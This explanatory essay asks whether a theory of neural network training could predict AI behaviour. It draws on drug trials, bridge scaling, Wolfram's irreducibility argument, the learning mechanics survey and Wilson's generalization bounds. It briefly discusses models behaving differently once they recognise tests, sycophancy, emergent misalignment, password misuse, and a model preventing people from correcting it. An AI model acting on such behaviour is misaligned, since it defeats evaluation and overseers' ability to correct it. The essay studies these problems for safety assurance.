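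Nobody has a comparable scale of severity for a language model's behaviour. A model can do well in extreme dilemmas, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, and still misbehave in other situations. So passing the hardest test anyone can think of doesn't show that a model will pass all the easier ones.

Medicines are a closer comparison. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. Even without such an explanation, a randomized trial can predict a drug's average effect if later patients resemble those in the trial and take similar doses. The molecule also stays the same between the trial and later use.

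Thalidomide shows that experience with a drug may not predict its effects under new conditions. A German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. It caused severe birth defects in thousands of children before the company withdrew it in 1961. Experience with adults who were not pregnant could not have revealed this danger. Regulators responded by demanding more thorough testing, including tests on pregnant animals, but they did not require a drug's mechanism to be known before approval. Testing under more conditions helps only with dangers that someone thinks to look for.

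A language model lacks some of the advantages that made drug trials sufficient. Its developers keep changing it, as OpenAI did with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, so results for one version may not apply to the next. Its users also keep finding new uses for it. And a model may behave differently when it recognizes that a scenario is artificial. Drug trials have a similar problem, since patients' expectations can affect the results, but researchers deal with it by giving some patients a placebo and not telling anyone who received the drug. Testers have no equally reliable way to stop a model from recognizing an artificial scenario.

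In an interview for Imbue's *learning mechanics* (2026), Daniel Kunin, co-lead author on the survey by Simon and colleagues, compares designing a neural network with designing a bridge. A bridge designer decides directly what the bridge will be like, whereas a neural network designer sets up a process that produces the model. The designer's choices therefore affect the model only indirectly, which makes it harder to know when the model will fail.

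Bridge builders can test a small model first, but Simon points out in the same interview that they need to know how material properties change with size. A bridge made ten times larger in every dimension weighs 1,000 times as much, but its supports have only 100 times the cross-section, so the stress from its own weight is ten times higher. A small bridge that stands up is therefore poor evidence that a large one will, unless the builder accounts for the extra stress.

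Simon compares this correction to the maximal update parametrization (μP), which adjusts the learning rate when a network gets wider. Nobody has a comparable formula for honesty. A developer who finds that a small model answers honestly doesn't know which quantity to keep constant so that a larger model will too. Josh Albrecht, a co-founder of the AI company Imbue, which funds Simon's research, says that with only a black-box understanding of bridges, the most one could say is "it didn't fall down yet". An important use of theory is identifying which changes matter, so that testers know when old results still apply.

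### Physics, biology and psychology

A theory good enough to design networks might still not predict how they behave. Simon and colleagues compare their own subject, the mathematics of training, to physics. They compare mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the internal mechanisms of trained networks, to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They expect all three to be necessary, and they place the mathematics of training furthest from psychology.

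The comparison implies that understanding the lowest level of a system may be of little direct use in predicting behaviour at the highest. A physicist who knew every law governing the atoms in a person's brain could not in practice calculate whether that person would return a lost wallet, but an old friend could make a good guess. People may likewise predict models better by studying their behaviour than by studying gradient descent. But the friend's guess relies on past behaviour, and it could be wrong if the wallet held enough money to change the person's life. Predictions based on a model's past behaviour could also fail in unfamiliar conditions.

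Lower-level theory could still help researchers check the assumptions behind higher-level methods. Simon and colleagues list several assumptions that interpretability researchers rely on, including that each feature, such as a topic or a trait, corresponds to a direction in the network's internal numbers, and that features and the circuits connecting them lie in particular parts of the network.

Measuring sycophancy with persona vectors depends on features being directions. If a pair of internal numbers moved around a circle instead of along a line as a trait grew stronger, a measurement along one direction would give the same reading, 0.5, at 60 and 300 degrees. Researchers could then mistake a strong trait for a weak one. With a theory of when features form lines, they would know when to trust the measurement, even if the theory could not predict the trait.

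### Computational irreducibility

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), argues that no general theory of this kind will emerge. His argument relies on computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find its outcome than to work through its steps.

Wolfram looked for the simplest systems that can learn. In one experiment, he used a row of cells in three colours. At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible combinations, so a rule is a list of 27 colours, one for each combination. The goal was to find a rule whose pattern dies out after exactly 40 steps. Starting from a rule that produces nothing, a program changed one entry at random and undid the change if it made the result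 worse.

The program succeeded, and different runs found different, complicated patterns. Wolfram then let each position in a grid follow its own rule from a short list. After 50,000 random changes, such a grid could reproduce a simple mathematical function. He could watch every cell but recognized no mechanism. In another task, he found by hand a simple solution that the random process would not normally find.

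He concludes that training finds some complicated process that happens to give the right answers rather than constructing a mechanism, like someone who builds a wall from whatever stones are lying around instead of making bricks to fit. As a result, designers who want to guarantee broadly what a system will do have to keep it simple enough to predict, which prevents it from making full use of computation.

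The argument is stronger against a complete account of what a network does than against guarantees about particular properties, as Wolfram's own systems show. In the 40-step experiment, a cell can affect only its immediate neighbours at each step. We therefore know, without running it, that a pattern starting from one cell on a white background cannot be more than 81 cells wide after 40 steps, however complicated it is. Similarly, even if a model's internal computation is irreducible, a developer can guarantee that the model will not delete a database by giving it no access to the database, as long as the access controls work.

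Wolfram's examples are also very small, and he infers irreducibility from how complicated they look. But researchers have found recognizable mechanisms in some neural networks. For example, networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, learn to represent numbers as waves. In the Imbue interview, Kunin says he and Simon have proved why this should happen under their model of training.

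Different networks sometimes reach similar solutions, unlike Wolfram's systems. Simon and colleagues describe experiments in which diffusion models, which turn random noise into images, produced nearly identical images from the same noise despite having different architectures. Language and vision models also seem to develop more similar internal representations as they improve, although the degree of similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it. This much agreement would be surprising if training only combined whatever pieces of computation happened to be available.

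Wolfram allows for "pockets of computational reducibility", where simple laws hold, and gives the smooth loss curves of large models as an example. In the interview, Simon also speaks of organizing pockets of complexity, but he expects researchers to widen them and link them into a theory within about ten years. They disagree about how far the pockets extend. Control depends on whether any of these pockets includes a model's behaviour, and smooth loss curves are not evidence that one does.

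### Learning mechanics and its critics

Simon and colleagues call the theory they expect "learning mechanics", because training moves a network's weights much as forces move objects. They want a theory that starts from the equations of training and makes numerical predictions that experiments can test, with its limits clearly stated. Their practical goals include greatly reducing hyperparameter tuning, developing tools for designing datasets, and giving AI safety a rigorous foundation. Much of their evidence that such a theory is possible comes from the exact solutions for linear networks, the limits for wide ones, the scaling laws and μP.

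They also make a bolder proposal, the discretization hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a practical network may be a coarse approximation to an ideal network of infinite width and depth. Engineers use a similar approximation when they simulate flowing water by dividing it into a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer. The hypothesis would help explain why larger networks usually work better. Researchers could refute it by showing that finite size brings some general benefit that nothing else could provide.

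Sceptics point out that people have looked for a theory for decades. Simon and colleagues reply that today's networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick and exact, and that other sciences also took decades. Some critics complain that language models are far too complicated, but Simon and colleagues answer that a theory of one part can be useful long before anyone has a theory of the whole. Other people think the real need is a theory of data, which Simon and colleagues agree is also necessary. Still others expect AI to work out the theory first. Simon and colleagues reply that people will probably work alongside AI for a while, and that anyone who wants humans to oversee AI should want a theory humans can understand.

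*Quick Paper Review*, a forum post from April 2026, praises the survey's clarity but finds the practical results thin. The reviewer says the field has mostly explained things people already knew. The main exception is the rules for scaling hyperparameters, which the reviewer says people could have found by experiment or from a very simple model. Engineers had told the reviewer that the theory was no use for large language models.

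This conflicts with Simon's statement in the interview that developers heavily used the μP method around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Some openly documented models have adopted μP, which supports his claim about its use. But the reviewer has a point about the source of the benefit, since some of it seems to depend on weight decay and the embedding layer, for reasons the original theory did not give.

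A few days later, after more reading and discussion, the reviewer conceded that the criticism had been somewhat too harsh. μP, which the reviewer had thought of as one brilliant person's invention, had grown out of earlier work on how signals travel through random networks. It was part of a line of research that builds on itself and makes predictions that experiments confirm. The reviewer still thought the field was far from an established theory of why networks generalize, why particular architectures work and which features networks learn.

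Other critics want a different kind of theory. In an earlier series, *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'*, the researcher Jesse Hoogland objects that classical learning theory has the wrong assumptions and goals. He suggests building on singular learning theory, which studies how the geometry of the loss surface shapes learning. Simon and colleagues regard that approach as another route to the theory they want, so the disagreement is mainly about methods.

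The reviewer's other objection matters more for control. Learning mechanics is not meant to explain the algorithm that any particular network has learned, so it could not be used to audit one. It is also meant more to predict averages accurately than to guarantee worst-case behaviour. Even if such a theory correctly predicted that a model would misuse a password in 1 task out of 100,000, the developer still would not know which tasks to block.

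A commenter on the review points out that almost any collection of enough molecules will behave like a gas, but the force needed to break a piece of metal can depend on the details of that piece. Loss seems to be more like gas pressure. Some behaviour may be more like breaking strength, in which case developers would have to examine every model separately, however good the general theory became. But emergent misalignment appeared in models from several developers, so at least some surprising behaviour is not specific to one model.

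### Is generalization already explained?

Wilson thinks theorists have overstated the mystery of why neural networks succeed on new cases. Zhang and colleagues showed that networks can fit random labels, which convinced many people that explaining this success required a new theory. Wilson argues that mathematicians had suitable tools decades ago and that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalization.

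He starts from a much simpler model, a polynomial with terms up to x¹⁵⁰. It can fit almost anything, but training penalizes the coefficients of higher powers more heavily. If the penalty doubles with each power, a coefficient of 1 adds a penalty of 2 for x and 1,024 for x¹⁰. When the data lie on a straight line, the trained polynomial is therefore a straight line too, and it uses the high powers only when the data require them. Like the networks in the random-label experiment, it can memorize noise and still do well on data with a pattern.

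The same preference for simplicity gives a guarantee. Suppose a network is stored in a compressed file of C bits, using a method that the researchers chose before seeing the n training examples. Then, with 95 percent probability,

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((0.69C + 2 ln C + ln 20)/(2n))

For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the penalty varies enormously with the size of the file:

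| Network | Bits | Penalty, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, 32 bits for each weight | 52.8 million | about 1,900 |
| Any network that has memorized random labels | at least about 166,000 | over 100 |
| A network that fits in 1,000 bytes | 8,000 | 24 |

The first figure is useless, since no error rate can exceed 100 percent. But some networks compress extremely well, and Wilson cites a guarantee that one with millions of parameters would misclassify at most 16.6 percent of new CIFAR-10 images. Random labels have no pattern to compress, so the bound correctly gives no useful guarantee for a network that has memorized them. The measures that Zhang and colleagues criticized could not distinguish such a network from one that had learned a real pattern.

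This is a good answer to the claim that no existing theory can account for the random-label experiment. The reviewer of Simon and colleagues' survey still regards that experiment as damning for older approaches, including the PAC-Bayes family, which is closely related to Wilson's bound. The numerical results support Wilson's view that such a bound can be informative. But the bound doesn't explain why training finds compressible networks, which Simon and colleagues regard as the main remaining question. Wilson himself calls it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias towards simplicity, and he also leaves open why neural networks are so efficient at learning useful representations.

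Some of the evidence he cites makes heuristic design look less risky. Researchers have trained image networks almost as well with full-batch gradient descent as with SGD. Others drew random weights until they found a set with a low loss, and those networks could do about as well on new cases as trained ones. If most solutions that fit the data also generalize, the choice of optimizer may matter less for performance on familiar data than the long search for good optimizers suggests, though it still greatly affects the time and computation needed for training.

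The guarantee doesn't extend to new conditions, however, because it assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training data. Suppose a model learns the curve sin(x) from examples between −0.5 and 0.5. The line y = x is very simple and fits them to within about 0.02, but at x = 3 it gives 3, while the true value is about 0.14. A preference for simplicity affects how the model extends the pattern beyond its training data, but the true values may not follow that extension.

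### Which assurances need a theory

How much any of this matters depends on what a developer wants to assure.

| Claim | What could support it | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks of a given kind | Tests on a random sample of real tasks | The model and the tasks stay the same, and testing doesn't change its conduct |
| The next model will reach a certain loss | A series of smaller models | The training recipe works the same way at every size |
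| The model doesn't behave well only because it recognizes tests | Readings of its internal numbers, checked against real use | The readings measure what researchers think they measure |
| The model cannot delete a certain database | Withholding access | The access controls have no gaps |
| The model will behave well in conditions unlike any that people have tested | A theory that connects training to conduct | Nobody has such a theory |

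Building up in stages is safer than one large jump. A developer who wants to use 1,000 times as much computation could get there in six steps of about 3.2 times each, forecasting how each model will behave before training it and testing the forecast afterwards. This gives six chances to discover that the forecasts are wrong, most of them with models much less capable than the final one. The approach works for predicting behaviour only if behaviour changes gradually enough for a problem to show up while it is still small. An ability to recognize tests is a particular problem, because if it appears between two stages, it can change what the later tests measure.

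Researchers can read a model's internal numbers without a theory of how training works. They can also change those numbers and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. This could reveal a problem that ordinary tests miss. But researchers can't yet recognise deception inside a network as reliably as an inspector can recognise a crack in an X-ray of a weld.

The hardest conditions to test are those in which failure would be disastrous. Developers can imitate a situation in which a model could prevent people from correcting it, but a fully realistic test would have to give the model that power. The argument that design by heuristics makes behaviour unpredictable is strong for these conditions, because nobody can derive the model's behaviour from theory or safely collect a sample of cases, and no milder test is known to be a reliable substitute. So nobody can currently give an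 assurance that the model will behave well in them, although this doesn't mean it will misbehave.

If Wolfram is right, a general theory will never provide that assurance, and developers will have to rely on limiting what models can do. Theory could first help testers judge which results carry over to a larger model and which internal readings to trust, if Simon and colleagues are right. Wilson's bounds cover new examples of familiar tasks, so they don't address this problem.
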